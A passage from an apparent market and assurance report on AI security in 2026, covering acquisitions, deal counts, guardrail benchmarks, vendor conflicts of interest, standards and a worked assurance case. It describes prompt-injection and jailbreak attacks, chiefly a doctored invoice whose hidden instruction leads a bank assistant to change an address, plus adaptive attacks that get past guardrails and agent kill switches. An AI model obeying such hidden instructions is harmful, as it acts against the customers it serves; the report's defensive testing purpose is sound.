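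On 15 June, SailPoint announced that it was buying Entro for $200 million, and 1Password announced that it was buying Apono for $300 million. Okta bought Permiso for $200 million in July, according to Momentum Cyber's *Incumbents Make Moves While VC-Backed Platforms Make a Splash* (2026). Including SGNL and Astrix, the five identity companies sold for a total of $1.84 billion, not far below the total for the eight deals from 2024 and 2025 that Forrester counted. But companies also use identity products to manage employees' access, so only part of that money was for controlling agents.

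### CrowdStrike, Fiddler and Dreadnode

In early November, CrowdStrike turned to testing and monitoring by agreeing to buy two more companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. It did not disclose the prices, but the Wall Street Journal reported $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode.

Dreadnode sells automated red teaming. Its platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, and ranks the weaknesses by severity. It also tests the servers that connect an agent to its tools (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). At the bank, the platform could show that a doctored invoice can get the assistant to change an address. It might not find the double payment, because that mistake can happen without an attacker.

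Fiddler covers more of that second problem. Developers can use it to evaluate an agent before launch and to compare models and settings. After launch, Fiddler traces the agent's decisions step by step, flags changes in its behaviour and keeps records for auditors. For the double payment, a trace might show that the assistant checked completed transactions but not pending ones. The bank could then fix that step, but at least one customer would already have paid twice.

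Fiddler can also block malicious prompts and harmful answers in real time, using models that it says add less than 80 milliseconds to each request. CrowdStrike acquired a filter for malicious prompts when it bought Pangea in 2025, so it will own two partly overlapping products. CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology as Falcon Observe and to build Dreadnode's into Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents.

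Alongside the two deals, CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. Chief executive George Kurtz stressed that the switch sits outside the model, where an agent cannot influence or rewrite it. But someone has to notice the problem first. If the bank's assistant wrongly changes 40 addresses an hour and the staff take 20 minutes to react, about 13 customers are affected before they stop it.

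When CrowdStrike announced the two purchases, it expected both to close in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year (November 2026 to January 2027), subject to the usual approvals.

### Other buyers of testing and runtime protection

Other buyers combined testing with controls on running systems. In August the firewall maker Fortinet acquired Virtue AI, which offers automated validation, runtime protection and safeguards for autonomous systems, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). Earlier that month Anaconda, which distributes software for programmers and data scientists, acquired Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance to its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

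Anaconda's customers use its software while building AI systems, so the company can offer checks before a security department is involved. This may help small teams that would never have bought a separate security product.

In February, Palo Alto Networks announced the $400 million purchase of Koi, which monitors the AI agents, coding tools and browser extensions on employees' computers. In April it bought Portkey, whose technology it planned to make the AI gateway in Prisma AIRS, the suite that had absorbed Protect AI. The suite would then offer red teaming, runtime protection and a gateway from one supplier, although three different companies had developed much of the technology.

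### OpenAI and Promptfoo

AI developers also became buyers. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was acquiring Promptfoo, a red-teaming start-up that had raised $18.4 million the year before, for an undisclosed price. Curry reports that OpenAI planned to merge Promptfoo's platform into Frontier, its own platform for building, deploying and managing AI applications.

Promptfoo tests language models and agents by simulating prompt injections, jailbreaks and data leaks. A developer writes a file that lists the prompts, the models to test and the results that count as a pass. In one test, the bank might upload a doctored invoice and fail the assistant if it calls the address tool. In another, the bank might ask for a different customer's balance and fail any reply that contains a balance. The software runs every test on every model in the file, so the bank can compare suppliers before choosing one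 and repeat the tests whenever it changes a prompt or a model.

This makes support for rival models important. Customers using OpenAI's models may welcome having the tests built into Frontier, but those comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google need the tool to work equally well with all three, and now depend on one of the three to maintain it. Even without intending to favour its own models, OpenAI might support their new features first because its staff know about them earlier. A separate problem is whether a tester owned by a model developer can be impartial about that developer's models.

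Curry's account of the deal includes no commitments on rival models or on Promptfoo's open-source code. But Promptfoo published its core software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change it, including commercially. OpenAI could release future versions on different terms, but anyone with a copy of an earlier version could keep using and developing it.

The licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep the software up to date. A red-teaming tool loses value quickly if nobody adds new attacks, and its connections to other companies' models stop working when those companies change their interfaces. The licence also doesn't cover paid features or anything that runs on the company's own servers. The bank could reduce its dependence by keeping its test cases in a form that another tool can read, since rewriting several hundred tests would take longer than installing a different program.

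Curry takes the purchase as a sign that even companies that have plenty of money and can hire find it faster to buy security technology than to develop it. OpenAI may also have wanted a feature that makes Frontier easier to sell to cautious companies. OpenAI could have had both motives, and we can't use the price to weigh them because it was not disclosed.

### Anthropic and Opaque Systems

Anthropic acquired Opaque Systems in October for a different purpose. Opaque works on confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a computer's hardware to shield data while a program processes it. Its technology lets AI systems use sensitive data under that protection, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026).

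Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent across a network, but a computer usually has to decrypt the file to work on it, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It could make the bank more willing to let a hosted model read account records, because the company running the servers would find it much harder to see them.

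The technology wouldn't help with the doctored invoice, because a model inside a protected area still reads the hidden line and may obey it. Anthropic's purchase is therefore better evidence that AI developers want to reassure customers about their data than that they want to test or restrain agents.

### Ownership in several layers

Some companies that bought a specialist have since agreed to be sold themselves. On 3 February, the data security company Varonis announced that it was buying AllTrue, whose product helps companies govern their use of AI, for $126 million. By early November, Proofpoint had agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion, Otto reported. A private equity firm owns Proofpoint. A customer that signed a contract with AllTrue in January could therefore have a supplier with three layers of owners within about a year.

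AllTrue's price was 2% of what Proofpoint agreed to pay for Varonis, so AllTrue's product is unlikely to have been a main reason for the larger deal. Proofpoint had announced its purchase of Acuvity, an AI security and governance company, nine days after Varonis announced its purchase of AllTrue. If the Varonis deal closes, Proofpoint will own both AllTrue and Acuvity and have a reason to merge their products.

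Fiddler bought a smaller AI security company, Lumeus, in April, seven months before CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler. Lumeus customers may have to move their settings and contracts twice in quick succession, first to Fiddler's product and then to CrowdStrike's. Customers can ask for contracts that require notice of a change of control, but they also need to check who owns their supplier's parent company.

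### How many deals there were

Momentum Cyber counted 12 acquisitions of AI security companies in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 10 in all of 2025 (*Cybersecurity Financing Surges 33% Year-Over-Year to $3.8B in Q1 2026*, 2026). The count had reached 29 by the end of June, with 17 in the second quarter.

The bank also projected an increase of more than 600% for the full year. Doubling the half-year figure gives 58 deals, an increase of 480%, so reaching the projection would require a faster pace in the second half. Momentum Cyber earns money advising on such sales, and a forecast of a busy market may encourage owners to sell.

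The number of acquisitions depends heavily on what qualifies as an AI security company. The table shows the category Momentum Cyber assigned to eight of the largest relevant deals in the first half of 2026.

| Announced | Buyer and company bought | Function | Price | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | CrowdStrike: SGNL | Identity | $740m | AI security |
| 13 January | CrowdStrike: Seraphic | Browser security | $420m | Digital channel security |
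| 3 February | Varonis: AllTrue | AI governance | $126m | AI security |
| 17 February | Palo Alto Networks: Koi | Control of agents and extensions on computers | $400m | Endpoint security |
| 4 May | Cisco: Astrix | Agent and machine identity | $400m | AI security |
| 12 May | Akamai: LayerX | AI usage control in the browser | $205m | Digital channel security |
| 15 June | SailPoint: Entro | Agent and machine identity | $200m | AI security |
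| 15 June | 1Password: Apono | Temporary access for people, machines and agents | $300m | Identity and access management |

Entro and Apono both control what agents and machines can access, and their buyers announced the deals on the same day, but only Entro is in the AI security category. Koi is in the endpoint category, although Momentum Cyber's *2nd Most M&A Deals in a Quarter* (2026) lists it first among the key AI security transactions of February. Moving Seraphic, Koi, LayerX and Apono into the AI security category would increase that category from 29 deals to 33 and raise its disclosed value by 80%, from $1.66 billion to almost $3 billion.

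The 12 first-quarter deals include those for SGNL and StrongDM, a company that manages access to sensitive systems. A narrower definition that excluded both would leave ten deals, still as many as Momentum Cyber counted in all of 2025.

Some of the increase may come from labeling more companies as AI security. Prompt Security's map lists 13 acquisitions in 2025 and 20 in 2026, more than Momentum Cyber counts for 2025 but fewer for 2026. This would happen if Momentum Cyber had begun to classify identity and data companies as AI security because they now describe themselves that way. Zeltser complains that vendors in this market name products after their ambitions rather than what the products can do, which makes classifying them harder.

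Momentum Cyber's category also includes companies that use AI for older security work, such as Tenex, whose AI agents detect and respond to attacks on its customers. Under the distinction in NIST's profile, Tenex defends with AI rather than securing AI systems. Tenex raised money in 2026 and was not acquired, so it affects only the funding totals, but Momentum Cyber presumably applies the same inclusion rule to its count of acquisitions.

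Counts of all cybersecurity deals differ just as much:

- For the first quarter of 2026, Kroll's *Cybersecurity Sector Update* (2026) has 75 deals and Momentum Cyber has 108. Momentum Cyber includes 44 purchases of service companies, such as consultancies, so a different rule for those could explain the whole gap.
- For 2025, Shin (2026), in *Cyber-security-related M&A*, counts 96 acquisitions worldwide, against Momentum Cyber's 400.
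- Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, has 37 for October 2026, close to Momentum Cyber's monthly median of 36 for the year to June.

Price estimates also vary. Kroll values the first-quarter deals of Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike at about $1.1 billion in total, while Momentum Cyber's figures for the same three buyers add up to $1.71 billion. According to Momentum Cyber, only one cybersecurity deal in six has a published price, so totals depend partly on which estimates a researcher accepts.

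Acquisitions probably did rise in 2026, because both Momentum Cyber's count and Prompt Security's show an increase. The size of the increase is much less certain. Acquisitions almost tripled in half the time by Momentum Cyber's count, but rose by about 50% by Prompt Security's.

### Which products may become features

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects customers to stop buying several kinds of AI security product separately. Zorz interviewed him in October for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026). Care had earlier defined the fraud prevention market at Gartner, and he based his forecast on what happened in that market.

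The first fraud products each did one thing, such as recognising a customer's device or applying a set of rules. Care says fraud prevention became a market when buyers realised they had to combine these signals and decide whether to allow each transaction as it happened. He thinks AI security is at the earlier stage, with discovery tools, prompt filters, guardrails and posture management each addressing part of the problem.

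He expects model scanning, AI bills of materials and most posture management to become features of cloud security platforms, data security platforms or developer tools. He says standalone detection of prompt injections is "on borrowed time" because gateways and the model providers' own guardrails will absorb it. He expects the surviving category to be products that decide at runtime what an agent may do, taking into account whom it is acting for.

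For the bank, such a product would assess a request to change an address in context. It might take into account that the customer had asked only about a payment, that the assistant had just read an outside document, and that the account had used the same address for nine years. None of these facts proves an attack, but together they would justify asking the customer to confirm. Because the product needs information from the gateway, the identity system and the bank's own records, it is harder to turn into a feature of any one of them.

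That need for information may also favour the large platforms. A company such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks already has access to much of it, while a start-up would have to connect to each customer's systems. Care's examples of consolidation are Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's of Cyata. All three acquired companies make products that control the identity and access of agents or machines, which is close to the category he expects to last. Customers could therefore continue to buy products in his category separately, but with few independent companies left selling them.

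In August, Gartner forecast that start-ups would keep entering application security and usage control, and that larger companies would keep buying them. This fits most of what Care says, since a start-up can develop a feature and then sell itself to a platform that needs it. Promptfoo, Portkey and Dreadnode all did roughly this.

The two forecasts are harder to reconcile on prompt-injection detection. Gartner's application security category includes runtime defence. If Care is right that gateways will absorb detection, some of the start-ups Gartner expects are entering a business that will soon move to the established vendors, which lead in gateways. Those start-ups would have to add something else, such as control over agents' actions, or sell themselves fairly soon.

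Funding gives Gartner's view some support. Momentum Cyber counted 79 funding rounds for AI security companies in the first half of 2026, worth about $3 billion in total. There were nearly three rounds for each acquisition. But a third of the money went to Cyera, a data security company that is worth $12 billion and has started buying other companies. Nearly another quarter went to Tenex, Armadin, Kai and XBOW, which use AI to do security work. Smaller rounds are better evidence that new companies are still entering the market. Care cited a count of 62 early-stage rounds across all of cybersecurity in the third quarter, worth $1.16 billion, although the number of deals had fallen at every funding stage.

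## What tests and certificates show about a combined system

Suppose the bank's guardrail blocked 98% of attacks in a laboratory test, its supplier is certified for how it manages AI, and a consultant has confirmed that the bank set the product up as the manual recommends. A doctored invoice may still cause the bank's system to change a customer's address.

This could happen if only typed messages pass through the guardrail, while the bank's app sends uploaded files straight to the component that reads documents. The laboratory tested the guardrail on text that reached it. The certificate covers the supplier's procedures, not the bank's app. The consultant compared the settings with the manual, which doesn't describe how the bank routes its files. Nobody has examined whether the assembled assistant resists attack, which is what the bank cares about most.

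Assurance is evidence, preferably from an independent party, that a system meets a stated claim. Most of the evidence a buyer can obtain supports one of three narrower claims: a product passed a test, a supplier has a management process, or a customer configured a product properly. This evidence is useful because a guardrail that does badly in a laboratory will probably also do badly in a customer's system. But even when all three claims hold, they can't establish that the combined system works as claimed, because failures also arise in the connections between products. Products can also weaken one another or miss the same attacks, as the six safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed combined did.

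### How researchers evaluate guardrails

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on guardrails against jailbreaks. They found that most evaluations measured how well a guardrail stopped the attacks in a particular collection, and often ignored the delay it added, the computing power it used and the requests it wrongly blocked. Many teams had designed guardrails for their own scenarios, often single-message attacks, which made results hard to compare.

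Their review classifies guardrails along six dimensions:

- when the guardrail acts: before the model receives the prompt, while it works, or after it answers
- how it decides: by fixed rules, a trained classifier or another language model
- how much it considers at once: single words, a whole message or a whole conversation
- whether it only inspects text or also alters it
- whether it needs access to the model's internal workings
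- whether it can explain its decisions

Some constraints rule out a product before anyone tests it. For example, a bank can't use a guardrail that reads a model's internal activity if the provider hosting the model doesn't expose that activity.

Wang and colleagues then compared 13 guardrail set-ups on security, efficiency and usefulness. They measured security by the share of attacks that got past the guardrail and the share that succeeded against the guarded model. They measured efficiency by added delay and graphics memory, and usefulness by the false refusal rate. The table gives averages over nine kinds of attack on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

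| Guardrail | Got past the guardrail | Succeeded against the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Prompt Guard missed about 60% of the attacks, but only 16% succeeded, because the model itself refused many of those it missed. The same guardrail would provide much less protection with a model that refused fewer attacks. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some characters in the prompt and compares the answers, raised the average success rate of attacks, mostly because the rate for one attack that unfolds over several messages rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

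The two columns are identical for GuardReasoner, Llama Guard and WildGuard when they check answers. This suggests that Wang and colleagues counted a miss for these three only when the answer was harmful. The first column therefore makes them look too good compared with guardrails that check prompts.

Attacks that adapt were much harder to stop. One attack, in which cooperating AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go, succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 set-ups and 64% of the time against the most resistant one.

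Wang and colleagues also ranked the guardrails by averaging five measures with equal weight. Prompt Guard came first. GuardReasoner, when set up to check prompts, had the lowest attack success rate in the study but came last because it was slow and used a lot of memory. A bank would give more weight to stopping attacks than to saving graphics memory, so it should use the separate measures instead of the overall rank.

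The guardrails varied as much in usefulness as in security. One blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Another, WildGuard, blocked more than 10% of that set when it checked only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also checked the answer.

The study tests guardrails from research and openly available ones, one at a time and mostly against jailbreaks. In the part closest to the invoice case, Wang and colleagues tried the guardrails that use language models on 203 prompt injections and found their ability to catch the injections "modest at best".

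### Comparisons of commercial products

Few comparisons of commercial guardrails come from people who don't sell AI security products, and few of those include enough detail for readers to judge them. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), written for ML6, a company that builds AI systems for clients, is one of the more detailed. It tested four products at default or nearly default settings on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of which were harmful.

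| Product | Harmful prompts caught | False refusal rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.453 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.700 |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.802 |

The F1 score is a poor guide for a company that rarely comes under attack. It combines the share of harmful prompts that a product catches with its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and precision falls when attacks are rare. Cisco's precision was 84.7% in this test, where more than a third of the prompts were attacks. At the bank, with 20,000 legitimate requests and 20 attacks a day, the same product with the same error rates would flag about 1,780 legitimate requests and 17 attacks, a precision of less than 1%. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because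 the bank's ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than ML6's harmless prompts, some of which were deliberately ambiguous.

Sendín's biography mentions collaborations with Cisco, whose product ranked first in the test. A buyer would want someone else to repeat the test, though the collaborations don't show that the result is wrong. The test also sent prompts to each product separately, with no assistant, documents or tools connected to it.

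Results differ sharply between rankings. *Agent Security Benchmark* gives Google's Model Armor an F1 score of 18.72%, against 80.2% in the Dutch test. The security company GuardionAI's own product comes first on this leaderboard with 86.33%, while Azure gets 42.98% and AWS 10.83%. Differences in language, attacks and settings could explain the gap in Model Armor's scores, and a vendor that designs its own test can choose all three.

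Vendors also test their competitors' products. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms on missed attacks and false refusals. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells an alternative to those guardrails.

A public body can set the test instead. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets. IBM's models took six of the top ten places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM did not write the questions, which makes its lead more credible. But only five of the datasets were new, so developers could have trained their models on some of the others.

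#### Tests by SecureIQLab

F5 hired the testing laboratory SecureIQLab to assess AI Guardrails, the product line F5 gained by buying CalypsoAI. F5 (2026) reported that the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. The announcement gives no false refusal rate for this test, so readers can't tell how much legitimate traffic the same settings would have blocked.

SecureIQLab also tested AI Guardrails together with F5's web application firewall, using about 40 test cases with ordinary business traffic in the background. Adding AI Guardrails raised protection against attacks on language models from 19% to 97%. This tested two layers together, but both came from one supplier, and web application firewalls are not designed to evaluate prompts.

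The product scored 99.33% on prompt injection in the first test and 95% in the second, so the share of injections it missed was more than seven times as high in the second. The same laboratory ran both tests, but the attacks and surroundings differed. A buyer who sees only one of the two figures will think it is more exact than it is. KuppingerCole's *Beyond Benchmarks* uses the 98.36% result as its example, while warning that claims about guardrails often lack reproducible tests.

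A broader comparison was due in July. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a test that the laboratory is funding itself. It lists 18 products under consideration, including those of Check Point, Palo Alto Networks, F5 and Google. The test has 24 attack scenarios and eight others that check for false refusals. One scenario hides an instruction in a document, much like the invoice, and another checks whether a product mistakes harmless invoice numbers for passwords. SecureIQLab does not appear to have published the results by early December.

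The score combines blocking with logging, which is also valuable, so it can't be read as an attack success rate. A product gets full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a log, and 25% for logging an attack that it lets through. A product that blocks every attack but logs nothing scores 75%. One that blocks and logs 70% of attacks, and logs the rest without blocking them, scores 77.5%, although three in ten attacks get past it.

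Vendors can also ask to withdraw after seeing their results, until the dispute period ends. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons, such as a product being unfinished, and lists a late withdrawal as "Tested, not published". Vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, and those with good results have more reason to pay. These sales and F5's separate contract with the laboratory give SecureIQLab a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it grades. Publishing some poor scores would put it in a better position than most to overcome doubts about its impartiality.

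### NSS Labs and its partners

In March 2026, NSS Labs, an older security testing firm, announced a programme for testing guardrails, with the test equipment maker Keysight as lead partner. NSS Labs said that nobody had validated such products through standardised independent tests, according to the company announcements collected with Inside Cybersecurity's *NSS Labs issues whitepapers on enterprise AI governance, launches testing initiative*.

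The firm also published two white papers developed with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. *AI security beyond the model* names two NSS Labs staff as authors and lists five contributors: two from F5, two from AWS and one from Microsoft. The announcements describe collaboration and support but don't mention payments, so it is unclear how much of the work the partners funded.

The first paper argues that securing the model is not enough and that companies need controls around it. This is sound advice, but it also supports buying what the contributors sell. F5 distributes the paper on its website. The paper tests no products, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a test report because F5's *Third-party testing* page lists NSS Labs' white papers beside laboratory reports on F5 products.

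NSS Labs (2026) published its test method in April. It planned hundreds of thousands of attack variations across eight areas, including agents' use of tools, and would not show vendors all the test cases in advance. NSS Labs fits each test to the features that a vendor documents publicly, and does not aim to name a winner. This is fair to specialised products, but a vendor that documents fewer features will face fewer tests, so a bank would have to check what the tests left out before comparing two reports. NSS Labs seems not to have published any results for AI products by early December.

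NSS Labs' record with firewalls is a reason to take the programme seriously, because the firm was evidently willing to publish bad results for large vendors. In November 2025 it tested seven firewalls, which scored from 46.37% to 99.59%, and found ways to bypass products from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Both companies fixed the faults, and within three weeks a retest raised their ratings from "Caution" to "Recommended", according to the same collection from Inside Cybersecurity and others. A rating applies only to the version tested, so a customer who read "Recommended" but hadn't installed the update still had the faulty firewall.

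### What standards and certificates cover

A supplier may offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the supplier assesses risks, considers the effects of its systems on people, audits itself and corrects problems.

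The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. A supplier could decide that missing 5% of attacks is acceptable, record its reasons and keep its certificate. The certificate also covers only a stated scope. If a certified company buys a start-up, the start-up's product may fall outside that scope until the company extends it.

ISO writes the standard but leaves certification to separate bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. This should make their audits more consistent, but the audits will still assess management.

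NIST offers no certificate for its AI Risk Management Framework, which it published as voluntary guidance in January 2023 (version 1.0). The framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document security, and to involve independent assessors or staff who did not build the system. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. A vendor that describes its product as "aligned with NIST" is usually giving its own opinion.

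The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance focuses on the people who assess AI systems. It found that the quality of assurance was uneven, skills were in short supply, and assurance firms had difficulty getting information about the systems they assess. The government planned to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification, and promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The roadmap does not itself certify any system, supplier or auditor.

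These documents are most useful to the bank as a source of questions. A supplier with a working management system should be able to say who decides when to release a guardrail update, what tests it runs beforehand and how soon it will tell customers about a fault. The bank can write the answers into the contract, but it still has to test the invoice.

### When the tester also sells the defence

After acquisitions between 2024 and 2026, several companies own both red-teaming tools and guardrails. OpenAI also agreed to buy the maker of a tool that tests OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. Such ownership creates a conflict of interest even when the testing is honest.

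Suppose a company's red-teaming tool contains 1,000 attacks, and its engineers used 800 of them to train the company's guardrail. The guardrail blocks 99% of those 800 and 60% of the other 200. The tool will correctly report that the guardrail blocks 91% of its attacks, but an attacker with new methods would get through 40% of the time.

A testing company's commercial interests can also affect which fix it recommends. If testers find that a doctored invoice can cause the system to change a customer's address, the cheapest fix may be to require the customer to confirm the change. A company that sells guardrails earns nothing from that fix, so it may recommend a guardrail first.

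When one company owns both the model and the test, the main danger is that the test's default settings could favour its own model. The company decides which attacks run automatically, how serious each failure is, and what counts as a pass. The standard tests might, for example, contain many attacks that it has already trained its model to refuse, and a customer comparing three providers might never notice such small choices.

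One advantage of combined ownership is that a model's developer can give its own testers unreleased versions, internal records and access to the model's workings, while outsiders often see only its answers. The British roadmap treats this lack of information as a real obstacle for independent assessors. But a developer can give outsiders the same access under contract, so this is an argument for better access as much as for common ownership.

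A company that employs both the red team and the guardrail engineers can also respond faster, because it can turn a new attack into a detection rule the same day without negotiating over who may disclose what. The firewall retests suggest that separate companies can do this in days or weeks, a difference that matters when an attack is already spreading.

An outside audit can reduce the conflict if the auditor reruns a random sample of the tests, adds attacks the owner has never seen, and checks whether anyone removed failed cases. A vendor that pays the auditor and sets the scope can still steer the audit away from weak points.

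The bank can use tests from its guardrail supplier to find faults, because a demonstrated failure is real no matter who finds it. But these tests are weak evidence that no faults remain, so when deciding whether to launch, the bank should rely on testers whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

### An assurance case for the bank's assistant

An assurance case states a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them, so that someone else can look for flaws. The bank's main claim might be that an instruction hidden in an uploaded document cannot change a customer's address unless she confirms the change in her banking app.

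The bank would limit the claim to specific versions of the model and the guardrail, specific permissions, and a defined attacker, such as someone who can upload 50 documents a day and read the replies but has no help from staff. It would also add two lesser claims. Confirmation in the app does not prevent false answers, so the first is that fewer than 1% of a defined set of doctored invoices should produce a false answer about a payment. The second is that the system should wrongly block fewer than 0.5% of legitimate requests, because a safe assistant might still be useless.

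#### Testing the layers and the whole

The bank tests a copy of the assistant with invented customers. In this example, the bank sends the copy 300 invoices doctored to make it change an address.

| Layer | Attacks that reach it | Stopped | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail checks the uploaded text | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Model may ignore the hidden instruction | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Address tool requires confirmation | 24 | 24 | 0 |

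None of the attacks changes an address, which is good evidence about the whole system as it is now. But only 24 attacks tested the last layer, and a control that failed one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of stopping them all. If a later guardrail update let more invoices through, the bank would depend on a control it had barely tested. The bank should therefore also switch off the guardrail in the copy and send several hundred unconfirmed address changes directly to the tool.

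The table can't show which layers fail on the same invoices, because an invoice that the guardrail blocks never reaches the model. The bank logs joint failures by running the guardrail in a mode that records its verdict but blocks nothing. Suppose the model then obeys 150 of the 300 invoices. The guardrail misses 10% and the model obeys half, so 15 invoices should get past both if the failures are independent, but 24 do. The bank should read those 24 first, because they may share a style of wording or a file format that both layers handle badly.

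Testers can use the same copy to see what happens when a part fails. NSS Labs warns that a safety classifier may time out and the system may keep running without it. Testers should disconnect the guardrail during an upload and check that the assistant stops reading documents.

Measuring false refusals requires a separate sample of real requests, with personal details removed, that includes genuine letters about moving house. If the assembled system wrongly blocks four of 2,000, the observed rate is 0.2%, and the true rate is below about 0.46% with 95% confidence. That supports the claim of 0.5%, but it could still mean around 90 wrongly blocked requests a day at the bank's volume.

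#### What 300 successful trials can show

The result of no changed addresses in 300 attempts does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives the same answer. To support an upper limit of 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the bank faced 20 attacks a day like those in the test, a 1% failure rate would let one through every five days on average.

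The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the bank drew them at random from the attacks it will face. Three hundred invoices made from ten templates are not independent, and are closer to ten trials than to 300. The assumption of random sampling is the more serious problem, because nobody can sample attacks that criminals have not yet invented.

Neither assumption holds against an attacker who adapts. Someone who can try 100 different invoices against a system with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance that at least one works, even without learning from the failed attempts. The attacker can then reuse the invoice that worked, which may succeed nearly every time. An attacker who studies each refusal will usually do better.

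The *BrowseSafe++* experiment shows how misleading the figure can be. Fixed injections against one agent succeeded on only 0.59% of tasks, and the same kind of calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.2%. That limit is valid only for the fixed attacks. When attackers could revise the text, they succeeded on 95.41% of tasks.

The bank should therefore add a test in which skilled people or software attack the system, see every reply and change their approach, within a set limit of perhaps two weeks and 5,000 attempts. The test report should give the number of attempts before the first success. If no attempt succeeds, it should give the limit and the methods tried, without turning them into a probability.

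The strongest evidence for the main claim is the system's design, not the test statistics. The address tool doesn't read the invoice, so rewording the hidden instruction can't make it skip the confirmation. An attack could still succeed through another route to the same record, such as an old service account or a call-centre tool that the assistant can also use. Engineers can list those routes and close them. The claim about false answers depends on the guardrail and the model and has no such control behind it, so the bank should trust it less, regardless of the test percentages.

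#### When to test again

The evidence applies only to the versions the bank tested. The bank should test again after any new model, guardrail update, extra tool or wider permission. For a small update, it can rerun the old attacks, add some new ones and repeat the sample of legitimate requests. It should keep some attacks secret from the suppliers, who could otherwise tune their products to the test. Contracts should require suppliers to give notice before they change a hosted model or guardrail, because the bank may not be able to detect the change.

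A change of ownership does not itself alter the software, so earlier test results remain as valid as they were. But the new owner may later replace a detection model, merge two products or move the service to other servers, so the bank should ask for the dates of such changes and retest after each one. If the bank's guardrail supplier buys its red-teaming supplier, the bank should also mark later reports from the red-teaming tool as coming from an interested party, and find another tester before the next major release.

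## Dependence on a few suppliers and shared components

A bank that buys its guardrail, gateway and usage control product under three brand names can still depend on one company if that company owns all three brands. The same can happen if the brands have separate owners but their products run on the same AI model, are trained on the same data or use the same cloud servers. Even where dozens of independent products are for sale, most banks may choose the same two or three.

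The market for AI security products can be concentrated in ownership, in components and in purchases, and each can change without the others. A hundred new start-ups would reduce concentration in ownership, but purchases would stay just as concentrated if few customers bought from them.

Ownership has become more concentrated at the large vendors. Palo Alto Networks (2026) quotes a Gartner report that calls it the "Company to Beat" in AI security platforms, partly because it bought Portkey, Koi, Chronosphere and CyberArk. The company chose which praise to quote, but the acquisitions are a matter of record.

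The evidence on purchases covers security products in general. IDC's *Three forces reshaping European cybersecurity buying decisions in 2026* describes a December 2025 survey in which 84% of respondents agreed that their organisation was prioritising security platforms. Software Strategies Blog, which published *AI security market size forecasts for 2030 split into two markets*, also compares the latest quarterly results of 17 listed security vendors. Their combined revenue grew by $2.53 billion in a year, and 61% of the increase went to Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and CrowdStrike. Part of the three companies' share came from Palo Alto Networks' purchase of CyberArk, and the comparison leaves out Microsoft and Cisco.

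Investors are still funding younger companies. Software Strategies Blog counted $790 million raised by six start-ups between late July and mid-October 2026, though Cyera raised just over half of it. Start-ups' products can lose their novelty quickly. Two start-ups that secure the connections between agents and tools raised their first funding in November and December 2025, and Cisco had a similar control in one of its products by March 2026.

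### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

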